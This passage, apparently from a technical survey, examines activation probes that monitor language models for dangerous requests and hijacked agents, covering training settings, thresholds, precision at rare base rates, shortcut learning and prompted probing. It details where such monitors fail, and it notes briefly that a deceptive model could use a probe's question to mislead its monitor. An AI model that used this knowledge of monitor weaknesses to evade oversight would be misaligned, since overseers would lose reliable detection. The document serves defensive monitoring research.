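Half of the 32 examples were high-stakes, and such examples are hard to collect when they are rare. At a base rate of 0.01%, an operator would have to review about 160,000 randomly sampled messages to find 16. Reviewing the messages that an existing probe scores highest would be much faster, but it would miss the kinds of danger that the probe can't yet detect. The improvement was also measured on the datasets that supplied the examples, so it is weak evidence of how the probe would perform on new kinds of traffic.

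### Choosing the training settings

The evidence favours using class weights for an attention probe when positives are rare, though they seem to matter less for a mean probe. With class weights, one mislabelled positive can count as much as hundreds of negatives, so a builder with ten positives should read all ten to check their labels. Class weights also push scores upwards, so the builder has to set the threshold afterwards, on data with a realistic mix of texts.

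EleutherAI initialises the query to zero and the value randomly. With several heads, the random values are necessary because heads that all started with both vectors at zero would get the same gradients and remain identical. With a single head, the builder could instead initialise the value to the weights of a fitted mean probe, so that the query's first update already reflects what that probe learned about dangerous content.

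A large initial query can put nearly all the weight on one token. Then f is almost equal to that token's value, so α_s (v · x_s − f) is close to zero for every token and the query stops learning. With only a few positive examples, the probe could get stuck this way on a word that appears in them by chance. *ReLope* reduces this risk by dividing the query logits by the square root of the activation's number of dimensions, which is about 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

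**Learning rate and training length.** Published settings for attention probes differ widely, and the learning rates in the table span a factor of 50.

| Study | Learning rate | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | 0.005, falling to 0.0005 | Up to 200 epochs |
| Bakker and Louizos | 0.001 | Up to 20 epochs |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | 0.0005 | Up to 100 epochs |
| Kramár and colleagues | 0.0001 | 1,000 steps, each on the full training set |

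The best values depend on the scale of the activations, so a builder can't simply copy them. The first three studies also stop training early if the probe stops improving. Early stopping works best with held-out positives, but a builder with only ten positives can hardly spare any. The builder can instead choose the settings on a related task with plenty of data, such as a synthetic version of the same target.

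**Weight decay.** At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Bakker and Louizos tried weight decays of 0.01 and 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.001 and at most about 200 steps, which shrinks the weights by at most about 0.2% and 2% over the whole run. Kramár and colleagues' settings, which include a weight decay of 0.003, shrink them by only 0.03%. At these values, weight decay has very little effect, and the number of steps has much more influence on how closely the probe fits its training set.

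This complicates comparisons with mean probes, which researchers often fit with a stronger penalty on large weights. If an attention probe performs worse, weaker regularisation may be the cause. EleutherAI tried four weight decays from 0 to 0.1 and chose between them by cross-validation. Anyone who does the same should check that the strongest setting changes the trained weights.

**Layer.** A poor choice of layer can hurt a probe's performance more than a poor pooling rule. In *ReLope*'s tests on images, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.820 at layer 24 but only 0.642 at layer 4. When positives are rare, plain accuracy is a bad way to choose a layer. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the activations of models that use software tools, found that for one model, always predicting the more common class was 99.92% accurate, while the probe was only 93.83% accurate. The probe's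 balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, was 96.91%, compared with 50% for always predicting the more common class. *PRISM* therefore selects layers by balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy can still depend on very few examples. That model produced 2,560 validation responses, so if all of them counted equally, the rare class had about two examples. With only two positives, the choice between dozens of layers would mostly come down to luck. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing layers on their synthetic data, which had many examples of both classes. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly, so layers close to 30 would probably have worked almost as well.

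## Measuring a detector of rare events

Most of the comparisons so far use AUROC, but an operator needs to know how many dangerous texts a probe catches, and how many false alarms it raises, at a particular threshold.

### Probes compared with language-model classifiers

McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes on Llama-3.3-70B with classifiers built from Llama-3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion. They prompted all six models to judge the stakes of each text. The models often refused to answer because the texts were harmful, so McKenzie and colleagues gave each model two possible answers, "high-stakes" and "low-stakes", and computed a score from the probabilities it assigned to them. They also fine-tuned the four smallest models by replacing the output layer with a linear classifier and training the whole network on the synthetic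 messages used for the probes.

The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across the six test datasets. They beat the 1-billion-parameter models, the prompted and fine-tuned versions of Gemma-12B, and the prompted Llama-8B. The fine-tuned Llama-8B and the two largest prompted models did better. The results for fine-tuning are less certain than those for prompting because they depended heavily on the training settings. Changing one setting raised Gemma-12B's AUROC on the ToolACE development data from below 0.7 to about 0.9.

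At a 1% false positive rate (FPR), the best probe caught only about 43% of high-stakes texts, while the best language-model classifier caught about 55%. The prompted Llama-8B also beat the probes here, despite its lower AUROC. This measure depends only on how many high-stakes texts score above about 99% of the harmless ones.

A simple model shows how much the two measures can differ. If the scores of dangerous and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines the distance between the curves, and therefore the TPR at any FPR.

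| AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 33% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

Real scores don't follow this model exactly, and the probes did somewhat better than it predicts. But the model shows why a detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can still miss more than half of the dangerous texts.

### From error rates to alarms

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. For a base rate π, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give it as

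precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A probe with a TPR of 43% and an FPR of 1% flags 430 of the dangerous conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 430 / 10,420, or about 4%, and it misses 570 dangerous conversations. The table repeats the calculation for 100 dangerous conversations and for the best language-model classifier.

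| Dangerous conversations per million | Detector | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Best probe | 430 | 9,990 | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | Best language-model classifier | 550 | 9,990 | 5.2% |
| 100 | Best probe | 43 | 9,999 | 0.43% |
| 100 | Best language-model classifier | 55 | 9,999 | 0.55% |

The base rate affects precision far more than the choice between these two detectors. Catching more dangerous conversations wouldn't help much either. With 1,000 dangerous conversations, a detector that caught all of them at a 1% FPR would still have a precision of only 9%. Reducing the FPR helps more, because the false flags fall in proportion. For half of the probe's flags to be correct at a TPR of 43%, the FPR would have to be about 0.043% with 1,000 dangerous conversations, or 0.0043% with 100.

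Whether 4% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged conversations. Blocking 9,990 harmless conversations to stop 430 dangerous ones would be hard to defend, but sending all 10,420 to a second check may take few resources. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language-model classifiers could work alone where false positives directly affect users. If a flag only triggers further analysis, they consider even an FPR of 20% to 40% reasonable.

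### Balanced test sets without ambiguous cases

Balancing a test set, as McKenzie and colleagues did, greatly inflates precision, though it doesn't change the expected error rates if the builder drops texts at random. With equal numbers of dangerous and harmless texts, a detector with a TPR of 43% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 98%.

This problem is common in related work. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that use records of an AI agent's tool calls to detect whether it has been hijacked. In the test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the examples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors, which also uses tool-call records rather than activations, had an AUROC of 0.879. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each correct one. With the same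 error rates, its precision on a balanced test set would be about 0.80.

McKenzie and colleagues also removed the borderline texts, which affects the error rates themselves. Suppose 5% of harmless traffic is borderline, and a probe flags 20% of it but only 1% of the rest. The overall FPR is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, nearly double the 1% measured without borderline texts. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision falls from 4.1% to 2.2%.

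The mix of harmless texts affects a detector's precision even if all the labels are clear. Abbasi and colleagues kept the base rate at 2% and varied only the share of hard negatives, and precision ranged from 0.117 down to 0.039.

A test set can also be harder than real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues' harmless texts come from sources such as medical reports and red-teaming prompts, which probably resemble high-stakes texts more than a request for a recipe does. A threshold that flags 1% of those texts might flag much less of a general chatbot's traffic. The false-flag counts in the table above could therefore be too high or too low for a given service, and the operator can find out only by measuring the FPR on its own traffic.

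### Setting the threshold

Researchers usually find the TPR at a 1% FPR by choosing the threshold that flags 1% of the harmless test texts. An operator can't do this for future traffic, so it has to set the threshold on validation data, which are separate from the training and test data. The error rates on real traffic may then differ from those on the validation data.

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on their validation data. With the weights they finally adopted, the error is

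E = (50 · F + 2 · H + 5 · M) / 57,

where F is the average FPR on ordinary traffic, H is the average FPR on hard negatives, and M is the average false negative rate on attacks. Their own formula appears to apply the weights to each dataset separately, but their published totals match only if we average within each type of error first.

The weights determine the threshold. Take three possible thresholds for an invented probe, using only ordinary traffic and attacks.

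| Threshold | FPR on ordinary traffic | Attacks missed | Error, weights 50 and 5 | Error, weights 50 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0% | 5% | 2.27% | 2.06% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 12% | **1.55%** | 0.73% |
| High | 0.1% | 30% | 2.82% | **0.69%** |

The medium threshold is best if missed attacks have a weight of 5, but the high threshold is best if they have a weight of 1, even though the probe misses 30% of attacks at that threshold.

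Kramár and colleagues deliberately used different kinds of data for validation and testing, to avoid tuning the threshold to the test distribution. The ordinary prompts were unrelated to coding in validation and all about coding in testing. Their overview of the data lists only two validation sets, ordinary short prompts and short attacks. If those were the only ones, the weight on hard negatives affected the reported test error but not the threshold. Using different validation and test data makes the test more realistic, since a deployed probe will also run on traffic unlike its validation data, but the chosen threshold may be far from the best one for the test conditions.

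A threshold can allow far more false alarms than intended when the data change. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions planted in a tool's output try to hijack an AI agent. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. Gao used 100 calibration cases, held out for this purpose, to set a threshold that would keep the false alarm rate at or below 10%. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate that high would have been less than 0.2%.

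Another probe in the same study ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. But at the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

### How the weights change the ranking

Kramár and colleagues published their results under two sets of weights, which differ only in the weight given to missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, beats the plain attention probe when that weight is 5 but loses to it when the weight is 1.

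| Classifier and weight on missed attacks | F, ordinary traffic | H, hard negatives | M, missed attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, weight 5 | 0.50% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 2.04% |
| Attention probe, weight 5 | 0.15% | 6.7% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, weight 1 | 0.50% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 1.32% |
| Attention probe, weight 1 | 0.04% | 1.7% | 44.2% | 0.94% |

For Flash with a weight of 5, the calculation is (50 × 0.50 + 2 × 16.9 + 5 × 11.5) / 57 = 2.04. Missed attacks make up about half of that total and about nine tenths of the attention probe's total, partly because the probe misses most attacks in very long inputs.

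Flash gives a yes-or-no answer, so its error rates stay the same under both sets of weights. For the attention probe, Kramár and colleagues chose a new threshold to suit the new weights, and it produced fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. The ranking would have changed even with the old threshold, because the probe's error would have been about 1.07%, below Flash's 1.32%.

Kramár and colleagues started with a weight of 1 and changed it to 5 after seeing extremely high false negative rates. Changing a metric after seeing results can favour a preferred method, so it helps that they disclosed the change and published both tables. The change also seems justified. A classifier that never flags anything has M = 100% and no false positives, so its error is 8.8% with a weight of 5 but only 1.9% with a weight of 1. Under the original weights, their mean-pooling linear probe scored 1.6% while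 missing 79% of attacks on average, hardly better than having no detector.

The weights also imply how bad a missed attack is relative to a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.01%, there are 9,999 harmless messages for each dangerous one, so giving the FPR on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the false negative rate treats one missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. With a weight of 1 on missed attacks, which makes the ratio fifty to one, the figure is about 200. An operator can instead decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack and calculate the weights from that number and its base rate, which is easier to defend than choosing the weights directly.

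### Variation across training runs

For the Gemini tests, Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. The table shows the test errors for two designs, using the final weights.

| Design | Seed with median validation error | Seed with lowest validation error | Seed with lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
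| Mean-pooling linear probe | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The linear probe barely varies across seeds, as we would expect from its convex loss, whereas the attention probe varies a lot. The attention probe's best seed would have beaten Gemini 2.5 Flash, but selecting on the validation data didn't find that seed. An operator can't pick a seed by its test error instead, because that error would then no longer be an unbiased estimate of performance on new data. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the selected seed closer to the best one.

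Picking the best seed on the validation data lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across all designs, with a median of 0.3, though it slightly raised the error for one design. Kramár and colleagues report that the choice of architecture matters more than 13 times as much. They compare the 3.9-point gap between the best architecture and the linear probe with the median gain from seed selection. The ratio is about 5 with the average gain instead.

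Probes take little compute to train, so trying many seeds makes sense. But if a study reports only the best of 100 seeds for one design and a single run for another, the difference in their scores will partly reflect how many runs each design got.

### What the confidence intervals cover

A probe's measured error rate is uncertain because training with different random seeds could produce a different probe, and using a different test set could produce a different error rate. Published intervals often account for only one of these sources of uncertainty.

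Kramár and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their probes' test error from 100 seeds. They fitted a smooth distribution to the seeds' validation and test errors, drew 100 new pairs from it, picked the pair with the lowest validation error and recorded its test error. They repeated this 20,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95% of results. They couldn't separate their three best designs this way, because the designs beat one another in about half of the draws.

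The prompted language models have no training seeds, so their uncertainty was estimated from the size of the test sets. An error rate p measured on n examples has variance p(1 − p)/n. Combining these variances with the final weights gives Flash's 2.04% a margin of about ±0.35 percentage points. More than half of the variance comes from one test set of 812 long harmless inputs, on which Flash raised six false alarms.

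The intervals for the probes leave out test-set noise, so they are too narrow and aren't directly comparable with Flash's. With a weight of 1 on missed attacks, the attention probe beats Flash by 0.38 points, which is only slightly more than Flash's own margin. The reversal in ranking illustrates well how the weights work, but it is weak evidence that the probe is better under those weights.

McKenzie and colleagues calculated their intervals from three training runs per method. They gave none for the prompted models, reasoning that the method is deterministic. But a deterministic classifier would still get a different score on another sample of texts. This sampling uncertainty is largest for MTS Dialog, which has only 43 high-stakes texts. If a detector catches 43% of them, the margin is about 15 points either way.

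### How many harmless examples are enough

To verify a very low FPR, we need enough harmless examples for false alarms to show up. Suppose a detector's true FPR is α. The probability that it raises no false alarms on m independent harmless examples is (1 − α)^m. If that probability is 5% or less, a clean result lets us say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below α. Solving for m gives

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α),

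which is roughly 3/α for small values of α. Gao uses the same formula to find how many harmless examples are needed to set a threshold with 95% confidence.

| FPR to verify | Harmless examples needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Verifying an FPR of 0.1% takes at least 2,995 harmless examples, and that is enough only if the detector raises no false alarms. With one false alarm, it takes about 4,700 examples, and with two, about 6,300. Even a detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the target, has a 78% chance of failing the smallest test by raising at least one false alarm. Measuring an FPR of around 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 100,000 harmless examples, which would produce about 100 false alarms.

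McKenzie and colleagues' largest test set has 1,492 harmless texts, and all six sets together have about 3,230, which is barely enough to verify an FPR of 0.1% even with no false alarms. MTS Dialog has only 43 harmless texts, too few to verify an FPR of 1%. Even with no false alarms on those texts, the true FPR could be as high as 6.7%. Kramár and colleagues' test data includes 33,132 ordinary short prompts, enough to measure rates of around 0.1% on that kind of traffic.

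A small calibration set also lowers the detection rate, because the threshold has to be set conservatively. Gao retested a probe on part of McKenzie and colleagues' data, apparently the medical reports, with 69 harmless texts for calibration. To be 95% confident of an FPR of at most 5%, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest score among those texts. On the test data, the probe then flagged only 1% of harmless texts and caught 50% of the high-stakes ones, despite an AUROC of 0.945. With more calibration texts, Gao could have set a lower threshold and caught more high-stakes texts.

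The formula assumes that the examples are independent and resemble future traffic. A thousand rewordings of one harmless request provide much less evidence than a thousand different requests. The examples also have to match the unit the operator cares about, such as a message or a conversation. If a probe has an FPR of 0.1% per message and the errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of harmless 20-message conversations.

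If attacks are rare, harmless examples are easy to get because the operator can use unlabelled traffic. If a probe flags 0.1% of a million random messages and at most 100 of those messages are dangerous, its FPR is between 0.09% and 0.1%. Measuring the TPR is harder because it requires labelled dangerous examples. With 50 of them, a measured TPR of 43% has a margin of error of about 14 points, no matter how much harmless traffic the operator has.

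## Testing whether the probe has learned danger or surface features

A probe with a low error rate on a particular test set may still be relying on an accidental difference between the dangerous and harmless texts in its training data. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and such a shortcut can fail when the data change. We can look for shortcuts by testing the probe on unfamiliar datasets, or by editing texts to change the danger but not the surface features, or the reverse.

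### High accuracy on familiar data, low accuracy elsewhere

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors of malicious requests on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. It trained each detector on at most 500 harmless texts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and at most 500 harmful texts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. It then tested the detectors on held-out texts from the same collections and on three new collections. The table shows the range of accuracy across the seven models.

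| Harmful training texts | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

Wang and colleagues put the drops at 15 to 99 percentage points, but their detailed results show drops of 4 to 21 points on Dolly and 56 to 99 points on the two harmful collections. The detectors therefore failed mostly by missing attacks. Using a larger model didn't prevent this, since after training on ForbiddenQuestions, the detector on Llama-3.1-8B caught 7.5% of HarmBench and the one on the 70-billion-parameter version caught 0.5%.

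### Changing the danger or the wording

To find out what the detectors had learned, Wang and colleagues first tested a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar collections. This shows that the collections are easy to tell apart by vocabulary, but the detectors may not have used the same clues.

Stronger evidence comes from a test in which GPT-4o replaced the dangerous terms in harmful requests but kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Detectors trained on the original requests correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of the rewrites as harmless and flagged the rest as harmful.

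Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless rewrites to remove the usual instruction format. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, and they concluded that the detectors depended on the format. But the detectors in the earlier test had also classified most unfamiliar attacks as harmless. A detector with that tendency would classify a harmless paraphrase correctly whether or not it relied on format. A better control would paraphrase the dangerous originals the same way, since a detector that responds to harm should still flag them.

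The last test used safe questions with alarming words in them, such as how to kill a Python process. The questions came from the XSTest prompt set, and the detectors flagged 40% to 80% of them.

We would expect these failures from the training data. Alpaca contains few harmless requests phrased like attacks, so training rarely penalised a detector for flagging the phrasing. Hard negatives like those described earlier would have supplied that penalty. The language models themselves could tell safe texts from unsafe ones. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether a text was safe, the models answered correctly on at least 96% of each collection tested.

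### How far the result applies to attention probes

Wang and colleagues mainly used a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, on the last layer's activation at the last token. On one model, they also tried logistic regression and a small neural network, which scored 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites. None of the detectors was an attention probe. Detectors on the first and middle layers failed on new data too. The first-layer detectors were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, even though the model had done very little processing by then, so the collections must differ in some simple way.

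An attention probe could respond to trigger words less or more than these detectors. Its query can give more weight to words that clarify an alarming word, but it can also put nearly all the weight on the alarming word itself, which a mean probe can't do. If format predicts the labels in the training data, training will adjust both the query and the value to use it. Nobody has published results of the rewriting test for attention probes, though a builder could run it in an afternoon.

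### Why McKenzie and colleagues found better transfer

McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic messages and still reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets. Both studies monitored a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so model size can't explain the difference. Part of the difference could come from the measure.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply while AUROC stays fairly high. Suppose a probe's totals follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −3 for harmless texts and +3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 0 classifies 99.9% of the texts correctly. If a new set of attacks has totals centred at −1.5, the same threshold catches only 7% of them, but the AUROC against the harmless texts is still 0.86, and a lower threshold would catch many more. McKenzie and colleagues' probes have a milder form of this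 problem. They consistently underestimate the stakes on outside data, which affects accuracy at a fixed threshold but not AUROC.

Besides using a poor threshold, some of Wang and colleagues' detectors ranked texts badly. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the detector flagged a larger share of Dolly, which is harmless, than of HarmBench, which contains attacks. With Gemma-3-27B and BeaverTailsEval, for example, it flagged 21% of Dolly and 17% of HarmBench. A probe that flagged texts at random would flag equal shares of both.

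The test datasets also differ. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the high-stakes and low-stakes texts come from the same source, so a probe can't gain or lose by recognising the source. Their tests were probably also easier because they lacked borderline cases and used development examples. The only two datasets without development examples were Aya Redteaming and Mental Health. On Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every language-model classifier except those based on Llama-70B, but on Mental Health they lost to nearly all the classifiers, and McKenzie and colleagues say they don't know why.

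There is direct evidence that the high-stakes attention probe learned more than vocabulary. A support vector machine trained on word frequencies from the same synthetic messages did far worse than the probe on the outside datasets. Wang and colleagues compared their malicious-intent detectors with word-count classifiers only on data similar to the training data, where both did well. Neither study ran the other's main test, and high stakes are a different target from malicious intent, so we can't attribute the whole gap between their results to better probes.

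### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

The remaining explanation is the variety of the training data. For comparison, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts, 105,000 texts in all. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the builder trains a probe on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this until each dataset has been the test set. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the datasets before splitting them, so the probe has always seen other texts from the same sources as the test texts.

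Fomin's main classifier is a logistic regression on the last token of the user's message, at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same position on the same model, so the main difference is the training data.

| Test on Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on two collections (Wang and colleagues) | Trained on all other datasets (Fomin) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench attacks caught | 15–42% | 91% |
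| HarmBench attacks caught | 8–29% | 43% |
| Dolly texts wrongly flagged | 6–14% | 0.4% |

The broader training set reduced both false positives and false negatives, which changing the threshold couldn't do. It was also about a hundred times larger, so we can't tell whether variety or quantity caused the improvement, though Checkervarty's results on synthetic data suggest that variety matters more. Some training datasets probably also resemble the test sets. For example, HarmBench was available for training when AdvBench was the test set.

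Even with this variety, Fomin found that AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. On three other models, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.165. These gaps may be slightly overstated because Fomin pools scores from many separately trained classifiers. If one classifier consistently gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even though each ranks its own texts well.

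Results on individual datasets are hard to predict. The Llama classifier detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, but the classifier on a small Qwen model detected none. On another dataset, with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the training data excluded that dataset. An operator can therefore learn little from a single average about how well a classifier will work on a new kind of traffic.

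The probe could label texts from 11 of the 17 datasets in the test (after Fomin merged two) just by recognising the dataset, because those 11 contain only one class. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset from its activation 89% of the time. But when Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks, so removing them also makes attacks harder to detect.

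Fomin also looked for shortcuts in sparse autoencoder features. Let w be a feature's weight in the full classifier and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is

r = min over i of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w.

A retention near 1 means the weight doesn't depend on any one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Yet switching off those 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.001, because other features compensated. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples, also didn't close the gap.

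Choosing one token to read is risky under these conditions. At the last layer, reading the final token before the model's reply instead of the last token of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%. The same change lowered detection from 71% to 29% on a set of attacks hidden in emails. Pooling over all tokens avoids having to choose between these positions.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested pooled probes in this way on 13 datasets, nine of which contained attacks, using two layers in each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B). For each held-out dataset, the study measured how well the probe ranked the attacks above a shared pool of harmless texts. The attention probe had a higher average AUROC than the mean probe in four of the six combinations of model and layer, and trailed by at most 0.002 in the other two. Its average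 lead over all six was 0.011. In *Probing and Steering*, by contrast, the mean probe did better on the two most unfamiliar test sets. The attention probe may have done better here because training on up to 12 datasets makes its query less likely to fit the layout of any one of them.

### Prompted probing

Wang and colleagues' models could identify harmful requests when asked to, which suggests asking the model about a text before reading the activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) calls this prompted probing. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of each text, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the resulting prompt. They suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at that token.

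Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, tested the method on a version of GPT-4o. They trained probes for harassment and violence on English texts and tested them on other languages, then did the same with single messages and conversations. In all four cases, prompted probes did at least as well on the new data as ordinary last-token probes with similar accuracy on familiar data. Their advantage on familiar data was largest with few training examples. However, the method needs much more computation than an ordinary probe because the model has to read a reformatted copy of the whole conversation. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a deceptive model could use the question as a signal to mislead its monitor.

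David and Fomin reduce the computation needed by adding a 29-token instruction directly after the user's message. The language model has already stored intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so it only has to process the instruction. After the probe has read the activation, the system removes the instruction from memory, so the model's reply is the same as it would have been without it.

They mainly wanted to know which part of the instruction helps. One version tells the model to start its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. A content-free control has the same format but calls the classes A and B, without explaining either. Another control tells the model only to read the message carefully. The table shows the percentage-point change in a last-token probe's results with each instruction, compared with no added text.

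| Added instruction | AUROC: Llama | AUROC: Qwen | AUROC: Gemma | TPR at 1% FPR: Llama | TPR at 1% FPR: Qwen | TPR at 1% FPR: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels improved AUROC almost as much as the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify improves ranking whatever the criterion, which is slightly too strong, because asking Llama to classify by length lowered its AUROC by 1.6 points. The real labels mattered more at a strict threshold. On Llama, they raised the TPR at a 1% FPR by 19.6 points, while the meaningless labels reduced it. An operator should therefore name the real classes, though David and Fomin caution that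 TPR at this threshold is noisy.

The control also rules out the words "malicious" and "benign" in the instruction as the source of the gain in AUROC, because "A" and "B" contain no attack vocabulary. The probe may still respond to phrasing or trigger words in the user's message, and David and Fomin don't claim that it detects actual harmfulness.

The case for using a classification instruction is weaker for attention probes. The table gives their average AUROC on held-out datasets, including results for a control that adds an unrelated fact about the ocean.

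| Model and layer | No added text | Fact about the ocean | A or B | Malicious or benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 47 | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| Gemma, layer 40 | 0.958 | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| Qwen, layer 31 | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.949 | 0.953 |
| Qwen, layer 27 | 0.968 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.949 |
| Llama, layer 31 | 0.928 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| Llama, layer 27 | 0.933 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.949 |

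The malicious-or-benign instruction raised AUROC by an average of 0.010, and the fact about the ocean raised it by 0.008. Most of the benefit for attention probes may therefore come from having extra tokens after the message, where the model can gather information from the earlier text. David and Fomin don't report the TPR at a 1% FPR for these probes, so the malicious-or-benign instruction could still help more than the ocean fact there. Experiments with prompted probing should include an off-topic control, because without one the whole improvement would seem to come from the instruction's content.

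### A language missing from the training data

Translation changes nearly every word of a text but leaves the danger the same. In a five-week student project, Wiryadi (2026) used translation to test linear probes of the kind McKenzie and colleagues trained. Wiryadi translated the outside test datasets into Indonesian, which was not among the training languages, and didn't retrain the probes. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 over ten random seeds. On Gemma 3 12B, it fell from 0.897 to 0.887.

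Both drops are much smaller than the 6% to 13% that Wiryadi reports between the synthetic messages and the outside datasets in their original languages. For these probes, a new kind of text hurt performance more than a new language did. But conversations written by Indonesian speakers could involve different subjects, slang and dangers from those in translated English conversations.

The result suggests that the probes don't depend on particular English spellings. They may still depend on particular ideas, because a language model can represent a word and its translation in similar ways. A probe that scores text too highly for containing "emergency" could do the same for its Indonesian equivalent.

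### What attention weights can explain

McKenzie and colleagues found this reaction in English. They wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand, including one in which a user had collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors and asked if that was wrong. Their attention probe classified this prompt as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when they deleted the word "emergency".

This deletion test shows that the word made the difference, but not how. The word could have had a high value, a high query logit or both, or it could have changed the activations of later words. Plotting the query logits and values side by side distinguishes a high value from a high query logit. In the two heat maps described earlier, the query logits and values agreed on "money" and "launder" but not on "jammer", whose high value received less weight than the low values of "research" and "purposes".

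We can calculate how much each token matters within the pooling formula. Let token k have weight α_k and value u_k, and let f be the total. If we leave the token out and rescale the other weights to add up to 1, the total changes from f to

f₋ₖ = (f − α_k u_k) / (1 − α_k).

The token's effect is therefore

f − f₋ₖ = α_k (u_k − f) / (1 − α_k).

Suppose that in the "jammer" example, the word "jammer" has a value of +6 and 5% of the weight, "purposes" has a value of −2.5 and 50% of the weight, and the total is −1. Leaving out "jammer" lowers the total only to −1.37. Leaving out "purposes" raises it to +0.5, which changes the classification if the threshold is 0. A plot of the values alone would draw attention to "jammer", although "purposes" decides the outcome.

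A plot of the weights alone can also mislead. If a token has half the weight but its value equals the weighted total, removing it has no effect, because the remaining tokens would produce the same total. A reader needs to see each token's weight and value together, separately for each head if the probe has several.

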